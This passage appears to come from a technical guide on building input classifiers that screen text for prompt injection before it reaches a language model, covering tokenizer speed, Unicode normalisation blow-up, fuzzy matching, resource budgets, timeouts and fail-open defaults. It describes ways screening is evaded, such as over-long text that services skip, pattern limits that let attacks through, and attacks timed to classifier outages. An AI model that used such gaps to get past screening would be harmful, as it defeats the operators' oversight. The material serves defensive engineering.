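Jiang and Gong speed up tokenization by narrowing the search for the last token. They arrange the tokens in trees, attaching each token to the second of the two tokens that form it. They prove that, for a given text, all the candidates that pass their test lie on one path through a tree, so the program can search that path instead of trying every candidate. They report speeds up to about three times those of Hugging Face's library and much shorter delays than tiktoken's on its worst inputs. The output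 is the same as standard BPE's.

Their program can also output tokens as soon as later text can no longer change them, so a learned classifier could start work before the whole document has arrived. With a guaranteed time limit, splitting the text first is no longer necessary for speed. But an operator can't just remove that step from an existing classifier, because the splits prevent some merges. Without them, the classifier would receive text tokenised differently from its training data.

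### Counting tokens to enforce a limit

Language models have length limits measured in tokens, so developers often write a check that tokenises the text, counts the tokens and rejects anything too long. With a quadratic tokenizer, this check can be the slowest step, and an application may take 50 seconds to reject a text. A limit on bytes or characters has to be applied first, because counting those takes linear time at worst.

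Checking a text's size in bytes can often replace an exact token count. In a byte-level tokenizer without normalisation, every token covers at least one byte, so a text never has more tokens than bytes. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and the longest token has 128 bytes. Any text of up to 8,000 bytes fits and any text over 1,024,000 bytes is too long, so the program has to count tokens only for sizes in between. English text averages about four bytes per token, according to tiktoken's documentation, so 8,000 tokens is about 32,000 bytes.

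An operator might therefore limit input to 64,000 bytes before counting tokens. A quadratic tokenizer is still unsafe at that limit, because an unbroken run of 64,000 bytes needs two billion checks, or about 20 seconds. With a heap, the same run takes about a million steps. The operator needs both the byte limit and the faster algorithm.

GitHub's package can also stop counting once a text exceeds its limit. This works well with a left-to-right method because the program never has to process the rest of the text.

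### Text that grows during normalisation

A size limit on the original text doesn't fully control the later stages, because normalisation can make the text longer. The Unicode Consortium publishes the greatest possible expansion for each form, with a character that reaches it:

| Form | UTF-8 bytes | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | 3 times (U+1D160) | 3 times (U+FB2C) |
| NFD | 3 times (U+0390) | 4 times (U+1F82) |
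| NFKC and NFKD | 11 times (U+FDFA) | 18 times (U+FDFA) |

NFC normally makes text shorter, but it is in the table because it splits certain characters and never recombines them. For example, it splits U+1D160, a musical eighth note, into a notehead, a stem and a flag.

U+FDFA (ﷺ) is a single code point for an Arabic phrase of blessing that Muslims write after the name of Muhammad. NFKC replaces it with the full phrase, which has 15 letters and three spaces. In UTF-8, this increases its size from 3 bytes to 33, with two bytes for each letter and one for each space.

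Normalisation expands a text of 100,000 such characters from 300,000 bytes to 3.3 million, and from 100,000 code points to 1.8 million. The classifier's map of positions also needs an entry for each resulting code point. If a later stage takes quadratic time, 18 times as many characters require 324 times as much work.

The program should therefore check the size again during normalisation and stop once the output exceeds its limit. Checking only at the end would be too late to save memory. The program should not reject U+FDFA itself, since the character is common in Islamic texts and does no harm there. Twenty occurrences in an article add only 340 code points.

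This expansion also means that a tokenizer that applies NFKC internally, as SentencePiece does by default, can produce more tokens than the original text has bytes. With such a tokenizer, the operator should apply the limits to normalised text.

### Long runs of combining marks

Normalisation also sorts the combining marks after each letter. Real text seldom has more than a few per letter, but Unicode sets no maximum. The basic method, swapping neighbouring marks, can take time quadratic in the number of marks. If 50,000 marks that go above the letter come before 50,000 that go below it, each lower mark has to move past all the upper ones. That takes 2.5 billion swaps, or 25 seconds on the example machine.

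A faster sorting method reduces this to about 1.7 million steps. The sort must be stable, meaning that it keeps marks of the same combining class in their original order. An operator who relies on a library may not know which method it uses.

Whistler's annex on normalisation offers a different solution, the Stream-Safe Text Format. Text in this format never has more than 30 non-starters, mostly combining marks, in a row after conversion to NFKD. If a run is longer, the program breaks it up by inserting U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, an invisible character that counts as a starter, so sorting can't move marks past it. Even a sort that only swaps neighbours then needs at most 435 swaps for each run of 30 marks, and fewer than 1.5 million for 100,000 marks.

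The limit is far above what any language needs, so it doesn't affect ordinary text. It also caps how much text a program has to hold back when it normalises a document in chunks.

The Stream-Safe Text Format splits long runs of combining marks by inserting U+034F, which is default-ignorable. A program that deletes all invisible characters therefore rejoins the split runs, and the next NFKC pass has to sort the whole run. A classifier can avoid this by deleting every mark after the thirtieth in a run from its private copy and recording the deletion, which is worth recording because runs that long are unusual.

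### Slow normalisation in Django

Django, a widely used Python web framework, has fixed several flaws caused by slow normalisation. According to its security notices, Python's NFKC normalisation is slow on Windows, so a string with very many Unicode characters could tie up a server. Django fixed its username field in November 2023 (CVE-2023-46695), its login and logout pages in April 2025 (CVE-2025-27556) and its redirects in November 2025 (CVE-2025-64458).

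The first correction skips normalisation if a user name is longer than the field allows, since the name would fail the later check anyway. The repeated fixes show how easily a program can have several paths to the same slow function. An input classifier is safer with the size check inside a single normalisation function that every part of the program has to use. Operators should also time that function on the system where it will run, because a test on Linux would not have revealed the slowdown on Windows.

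### Approximate matching

Normalisation doesn't correct spelling mistakes. A matcher can still match misspelled words by using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Menu" and "menus" have a distance of 1. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "mneu", counts as two edits under this definition, although some versions count it as one.

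To find a phrase within a longer text, the program fills in a table with a row for each character of the phrase and a column for each character of the text. Here it looks for "cat" in "scut":

| | Start | s | c | u | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| t | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each cell gives the fewest edits that turn the phrase up to that row into some stretch of text ending at that column. The first row contains only zeros because a match may start anywhere. If the row's and column's characters are the same, the program copies the number diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise it adds 1 to the smallest of that number, the number above and the number to the left. The last cell of the bottom row is 1, so a stretch ending there ("cut") is one edit from "cat".

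For each phrase, the number of table cells to compute is the length of the text times the length of the phrase. A 20-character phrase and a 100,000-character text require two million cells, and 500 such phrases require a billion. At one step per cell, the example machine needs ten seconds. Aho–Corasick would find exact copies of the same phrases in about 200,000 steps.

A developer can easily make this much worse by applying an ordinary string-comparison function to every stretch of text the same length as the phrase. Each comparison then has its own table of 20 × 20 cells. The total for 500 phrases rises to 20 billion cells, which take more than three minutes, because the program compares the same characters again and again.

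One way to reduce the work is a banded comparison. If the operator allows at most two edits, the program fills in only the cells within two places of the table's diagonal, because any path that leaves this band needs more than two edits. For two 20-character strings, that means at most 100 cells instead of 400. This method suits a program that has already chosen which stretch of text to compare, but not one that tries every starting point.

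Gene Myers's 1999 bit-parallel algorithm is usually better for searching a whole text. It packs the differences between neighbouring cells into the bits of a few machine words, so a 64-bit machine can update a whole column at once for phrases of up to 64 characters. The work per character doesn't depend on what the text contains, so the worst case is easy to calculate, though it still grows in proportion to the number of phrases.

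An index can avoid most comparisons on ordinary text. If a match may differ from a phrase by at most two edits, the program divides the phrase into three parts, at least one of which must appear unchanged in any match. Aho–Corasick can search for the parts of all 500 phrases in one pass. The program then calculates edit distances only near the parts it finds, using perhaps 24 characters of text and 480 cells each time.

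This saving disappears on hostile text. If 100 of the phrases start with "ignore" and a space, and the text repeats those seven characters to a length of 100,000, the program finds about 14,000 places to check for each phrase. The stretches it checks overlap, so it processes the same text repeatedly and fills in nearly 700 million cells. The plain table would need only 200 million for those phrases. An indexed matcher therefore has to merge overlapping stretches or limit the number of places it checks.

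Approximate matching also raises false alarms on short words, since "cat" is one edit away from "cut", "car" and "bat". The operator should allow more edits in long phrases than in short ones, and none in the shortest.

Approximate matching works best after cleaning. Without cleaning, every look-alike letter or invisible character counts as an edit, so a writer who inserts three zero-width spaces exceeds a limit of two. The cleaning steps remove all three in a single linear pass, leaving the edit limit for real misspellings. A learned classifier may also recognise many of those misspellings, so an operator should first measure how many attacks approximate matching catches that the other stages miss.

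## Setting limits and deciding what happens when they are reached

Even with faster algorithms at every stage, the operator has to set limits and decide how to handle texts that exceed them. OWASP uses the term unbounded consumption for the risk that an application lets people use a language model excessively and without control. This risk came tenth in OWASP's 2025 list, and SC Media puts it sixth in the 2026 edition. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limits on input size, processing time, queued actions and the number of requests from each source. The entry contains no figures, and the right ones depend on the application.

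### A budget for each stage

The budgets below are invented, for a classifier that checks e-mails and short web pages.

| Resource | Example budget | When the program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes received | 64,000 | while the data arrives |
| Code points after normalisation | 80,000 | during normalisation |
| Tokens | 20,000 | during tokenisation |
| Matching steps | 50 million | inside the matcher |
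| Time for one text | 2 seconds | throughout all stages |
| Memory for one text | 500 MB | throughout all stages |
| Texts in progress | 8, with 16 more waiting | before accepting a text |

The last three budgets depend on one another. Checking eight texts at once, at 500 MB each, takes 4 GB of memory. If every text takes the full two seconds, the classifier completes four texts a second, and the last of the 16 waiting texts starts after at most four seconds. With an unlimited queue, the wait could grow until users gave up, and the classifier would keep checking texts that nobody needed any more. Each sender also needs a limit, or one sender could take up all eight places.

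The program must check the text's size before any step that can enlarge it, to protect that step, and again during the step, to protect later ones. Two such steps are NFKC normalisation, which can turn one code point into 18, and decompression. Servers often accept gzip data, and gzip can shrink repetitive text about a thousandfold, so 64,000 bytes may unpack to more than 60 million.

A single length limit applied late in processing doesn't protect the earlier steps from long inputs. Guard Core's *Detection Engine*, the documentation of a program that screens web requests, describes a limit of 10,000 characters that applies only after the program has normalised the text, decoded it and collapsed its white space. Applying the limit late stops a sender from using a long run of spaces to push the important part beyond it. But the earlier steps still process the full text, so the web server in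 front needs its own size limit.

### The fastapi-guard patches

A limit can also be in the wrong place. FastAPI Guard, a security library for Python web applications, searches requests for scripts, database commands and similar attacks. It does not look for prompt injection, but like an input classifier, it runs a list of patterns over untrusted text.

In July 2025, OSV's *GHSA-j47q-rc62-w448* (2025) reported that some of these patterns took polynomial time (CVE-2025-53539). The advisory includes three measurements with repetitive text, and the lengths below follow from its test program.

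| Length of text | Time for one request |
|---|---|
| about 400 characters | 3.8 seconds |
| about 800 characters | 78 seconds |
| about 1,600 characters | more than 15 minutes |

According to the advisory, processing time grows with the fifth power of the text's length, so doubling the text should multiply the time by 32. The measured increase between the first two rows was about 21-fold. That is still too steep for a size limit to control, since many ordinary requests are longer than 800 characters. The library ran these patterns by default, and a single-threaded server process could not answer other requests while they ran.

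Version 3.0.1 fixed the delays by limiting the repetitions inside the patterns. For example, the pattern for script tags had skipped over a tag's attributes with `[^>]*`, which accepts any number of characters other than >. The new pattern used `[^>]{0,100}`, which accepts at most 100. HTML has no such limit, so a script tag with longer attributes no longer matched. Sixteen days after the first advisory, OSV's *GHSA-rrf6-pxg8-684g* (2025) reported that attackers could get past most of the library's patterns in this way (CVE-2025-54365).

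The second flaw received a higher severity score than the first, 7.8 compared with 6.9. Its score is based on a high impact on availability and a low impact on data integrity, which is odd because the flaw lets attacks through and delays nothing. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-54365 Detail*, lists no independent score.

A length limit inside a pattern narrows what the pattern detects. When a tag exceeds the limit, the matcher returns "no match", as it would for a harmless request, and the program treats the text as safe. A limit on the whole request gives a separate result, "too long", so the program can reject the request or handle it another way.

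Some limits belong inside patterns, such as a limit on the gap between the words of a phrase, which also reduces false alarms. In the script pattern, however, the developer limited the length of the attributes only to make matching faster, since their length did not affect whether the tag was dangerous. A linear-time engine would have removed the delay without changing what the pattern matched.

Version 3.0.2 of FastAPI Guard fixed the bypass. Wiz's *CVE-2025-54365*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the fix partly to a new time limit for patterns. This fits the library's later documentation, which lists limits of two seconds for each pattern and 10,000 characters for the content.

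### Timeouts that stop the work

A timeout protects a server only if it ends the computation. Guard Core, by the same developer, runs each search in a separate thread and waits for the result. If the time runs out, the program tries to cancel the search, then returns `None`. But Python can't cancel a search that has already started, and the published code can't return until the thread finishes. Python's standard regular-expression engine also normally keeps the program's other threads from running during a search. A slow search would therefore hold up the program until it finished, whatever the time limit.

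A search that times out returns `None`, as does one that finishes without finding anything, so a timeout looks like a clean result. A matcher needs at least three results: match, no match and no answer.

A more reliable design runs the patterns in a separate process, which the operating system can stop at any time and which can have its own memory limit. Starting a process for every text would be slow, so the program keeps several ready and replaces any it has to stop. An engine that counts its own steps can also stop itself. Step counts are repeatable, whereas a check that takes 1.9 seconds on a quiet server may exceed a two-second limit on a busy one. rennf93's *Detection Tuning*, Guard Core's guide to these settings, warns that a half-second limit may cause the program to miss attacks in complex inputs.

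Separate timeouts for each step can add up to a long delay. With 50 patterns and a two-second limit on each, a text could take 100 seconds without exceeding any limit. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes the same effect in AISIX, a gateway that passes text to Microsoft's classifier in chunks of up to 10,000 characters. The gateway limits the time for each call but has no overall deadline or maximum number of chunks. A text of a million characters needs 100 calls, one after another, which would take 30 seconds at 0.3 seconds each. A single deadline for the whole text prevents this if each stage receives only the time that remains.

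### Rejecting, truncating or splitting long text

Rejecting a long text is the simplest response, and it keeps unscreened text from reaching the guarded model. This works well for a chat box, where the user can shorten the message and try again, but badly for an agent that has to read contracts or long web pages.

Truncating means passing only part of the text, usually the beginning, to both the classifier and the guarded model. The program that truncates the text should convert the cutoff to a position in the original text, because the classifier and the model count tokens differently. It should also tell the user that the text was cut. Otherwise the user may, for example, rely on a summary of a contract without knowing that the model never received the last ten pages.

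Guard Core searches long text for 21 signs of an attack, such as the beginning of a script tag. It keeps about 100 characters on each side of every match and fills the remaining space with other text. This improves on cutting at a fixed point, but it prioritises only text near known patterns, so it would do little to help a learned classifier that is supposed to catch unfamiliar wording. The search also stops after about 100 matches, so a long run of harmless matches could end it before it reaches an attack.

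Splitting covers the whole text. The program divides it into windows that the learned classifier can read and usually lets neighbouring windows overlap. For a text of n tokens, a window of w and an overlap of o, the first window covers w tokens and each later one adds w − o new tokens. The number of windows is therefore

ceil((n − o) / (w − o))

where ceil means rounding up. With 10,000 tokens, windows of 512 and an overlap of 64, this is 9,936 / 448, or 22.2, which rounds up to 23.

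Splitting also saves computation because attention then compares tokens only within the same window. If the program pads the last window to full length, the 23 windows contain 512 × 512 pairs each, or about 6.0 million in total, compared with 100 million for a single pass over all 10,000 tokens. Total computation falls by a smaller proportion because much of a model's work depends only on the number of tokens, which the overlap and padding raise from 10,000 to 11,776.

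### What windows miss and what they flag

With an overlap of 64 tokens, any phrase of up to 65 tokens appears whole in at least one window. That is about 260 characters of English, enough for most single instructions. An overlap of 256 tokens would raise this limit to 257 tokens but require 39 windows instead of 23.

No reasonable overlap between windows helps if the parts of an instruction are pages apart. One paragraph might define a harmless-sounding code word, and another, several windows later, might contain an instruction to act on it. The guarded model receives both paragraphs together, but the classifier scores them separately. Like stripping markup, splitting can also cause false alarms by separating a quoted attack from the text that explains it.

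False alarms also accumulate with the number of windows. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless windows and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 23 is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% for the whole document, the rate per window would have to be about 0.044%. In practice, errors cluster, since an article about security may cause several and a recipe none, so the rate for documents will usually be lower than 21%. An operator has to measure it on complete documents of realistic length.

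A stricter threshold for each window reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more attacks. Before changing the threshold, the operator could send a flagged window and the text on either side of it to a larger model, which restores some of the missing context.

### Shortening repeated runs

Much long text is repetitive, so a program can save work by shortening runs before matching, for instance by reducing any run of more than ten identical characters or tokens to ten. In the Stack Exchange outage, this would have cut the backtracking on the 20,000 spaces from about 200 million steps to 55. If the program also recognised repeated lines, a learned classifier would need three windows instead of 23 to process a log of 10,000 tokens in which 9,000 come from repetitions of one line.

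The method does not help against hostile text that avoids exact repetition, and it is less necessary with a linear-time matcher. It also changes legitimate text. The next table shows a strict limit of three.

| Text | Before | After | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1000000 | 1000 | a million becomes a thousand |
| Table with commas between columns | `7,,,,,9` | `7,,,9` | the 9 moves from column six to column four |
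| Python code | lines indented by 4 and 8 spaces | both indented by 3 | the program's structure disappears |
| Log | 500 identical error lines | 3 lines | the number of errors disappears |

A higher limit on repeated characters damages less text but also shortens the input less. The limit for letters can be low, since ordinary English words never repeat a letter more than twice in a row, but a limit of one would turn "good" into "god". Digits should be exempt. The limit for white space depends on what will read the normalised copy. Guard Core reduces every run of white space to a single space, which suits a pattern matcher but would remove the layout of tables and code that a learned classifier may have seen in training.

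The program should shorten long runs of a repeated character only in the pattern matcher's own copy of the text, and only after normalisation, so that different encodings of the same character count as one run. It should record the original length of each run it shortens, because a run of 50,000 identical characters is unusual enough to report to the final decision stage, even if the characters are harmless.

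### Limits in commercial services

An operator who rents a classifier has to work within its provider's limits. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which looks for jailbreaks and injections, accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents with a combined limit of 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. Google Cloud publishes more detailed limits for its equivalent, Model Armor. Amazon's limits for Bedrock Guardrails include 1,500 calls a minute for the InvokeGuardrailChecks operation, according to AWS's *Quotas*.

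| Service | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters of prompt, 10,000 of documents | error |
| Model Armor, injection filter | 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters | a match if the filter found one, otherwise "skipped" |
| Model Armor, files | 4 MB | no scan |
| Model Armor, web addresses | 256 | no scan of the remaining addresses |
| Bedrock, InvokeGuardrailChecks | 1,500 calls a minute | error, also possible after a sudden burst |

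Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documents the error in the table's first row. An error is inconvenient but hard to overlook. Model Armor's `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` result is easier to mishandle, because an application that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` will let through every over-long text in which the filter found nothing.

These limits change quickly. In June 2025 the injection filter's limit was 2,000 tokens, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection became less accurate on longer text and that the service returned no error. In August 2026 Google Cloud listed a limit of 10,000 tokens, which has since risen to 65,536. An operator who hard-coded the old limit would now split text unnecessarily. Assuming too high a limit is a more dangerous mistake when the service returns no error.

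In February 2025 Amazon also doubled its limit on calls to another operation, ApplyGuardrail, from 25 to 50 a second (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025). A customer who exceeds a rate limit gets no verdict, even on a short text, so the application must retry later or decide without one.

Several gateways split long prompts automatically so that users don't have to handle Microsoft's limit themselves. TrueFoundry's gateway sends at most 9,500 characters at a time because it and Microsoft count characters differently, according to TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*. This 5% margin is enough for English but may not be enough for a message full of emoji, which are one character each if a program counts code points and two if it counts the 16-bit units that some programming languages use.

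Splitting also increases the operator's bill, so a limit on total length protects the budget as well as the server. According to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, the documentation of another gateway, Microsoft charges for each chunk in units of 1,000 characters, rounded up. The sample settings give a price of $0.38 per 1,000 units. At that price, screening a text of a million characters would cost $0.38, and screening a thousand such texts an hour would cost $380 an hour. OWASP calls an attack that runs up such charges "denial of wallet".

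Documented limits may also be wrong. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that a different Microsoft classifier, with a documented limit of 7,500 characters, gave the expected answer at 750 characters but the opposite answer at 751, and returned no error. This is one customer's report, but an operator can easily run a similar test by putting a known injection at the beginning, middle and end of texts of increasing length and checking that the service still finds it.

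### Failing open and failing closed

When a stage gives no answer, the application still has to handle the text. Blocking it (failing closed) protects the guarded model but makes the assistant unavailable. Letting it through (failing open) has the opposite effect.

Products differ in their defaults. AISIX fails closed unless the operator changes a setting. LiteLLM's gateway also blocks attachments that Model Armor can't scan, including files over 4 MB, but operators can choose to let them through unscanned, according to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*. Vertex, Google's platform for running models, can skip Model Armor and continue when the classifier is unavailable, according to Google documentation cited in Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*. Promptfoo notes that a normal reply from the model therefore doesn't prove that any screening took place, and recommends logging skipped checks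 separately from clean ones.

Suppose a classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the system fails closed, users can't use it during those hours. If it fails open, only 0.1% of attacks would go unscreened, assuming outages and attacks were unrelated. But an attacker who can cause an outage can also time an attack to coincide with it. The flaw in Red Hat's detector made this possible in installations that failed open.

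The response to a failure should depend on its cause. If one text exceeds its own budget, the program can block that text and continue to serve everyone else. The block normally affects only the sender, although a stranger could make a popular page unreadable to an agent by posting one enormous comment. Checking each comment separately avoids this. If the whole classifier is down, failing closed (blocking all input) affects every user, and the right choice depends on what the guarded model can do. An assistant that only suggests recipes can reasonably continue without screening, but an agent that can send money should stop until screening is restored.

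OWASP recommends keeping part of a system working under heavy load instead of letting all of it fail. Several responses between opening and closing do this:

| Response | What still works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the unscreened text | answers based on other text | incomplete answers |
| Use only the pattern matcher | all functions | reworded attacks |
| Remove the model's tools | answers and summaries | false or misleading answers |
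| Ask the user to confirm each action | all functions, more slowly | approval without careful reading |
| Send the text to a human reviewer | all functions, after a delay | mistakes and backlogs |

Removing tools suits agents particularly well, since an injected instruction to forward an e-mail has no effect if the model can't send one. The tools must stay off for as long as the unscreened text remains in the conversation, because the model could still follow the instruction if the application restored them for the next message. The application also has to stop the reply from loading images or other content from outside addresses, because a web address can carry private data to an attacker even when the model has no tools.

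Human review also needs limits. If an application handles a million texts a day and screening ends without an answer for 0.1% of them, reviewers receive 1,000 texts a day. At two minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work. An attacker can add to this by submitting more texts that exceed the screening limits, so the review queue needs a maximum length and a limit for each sender. Once the queue is full, the application should block further unscreened texts or remove the model's tools.
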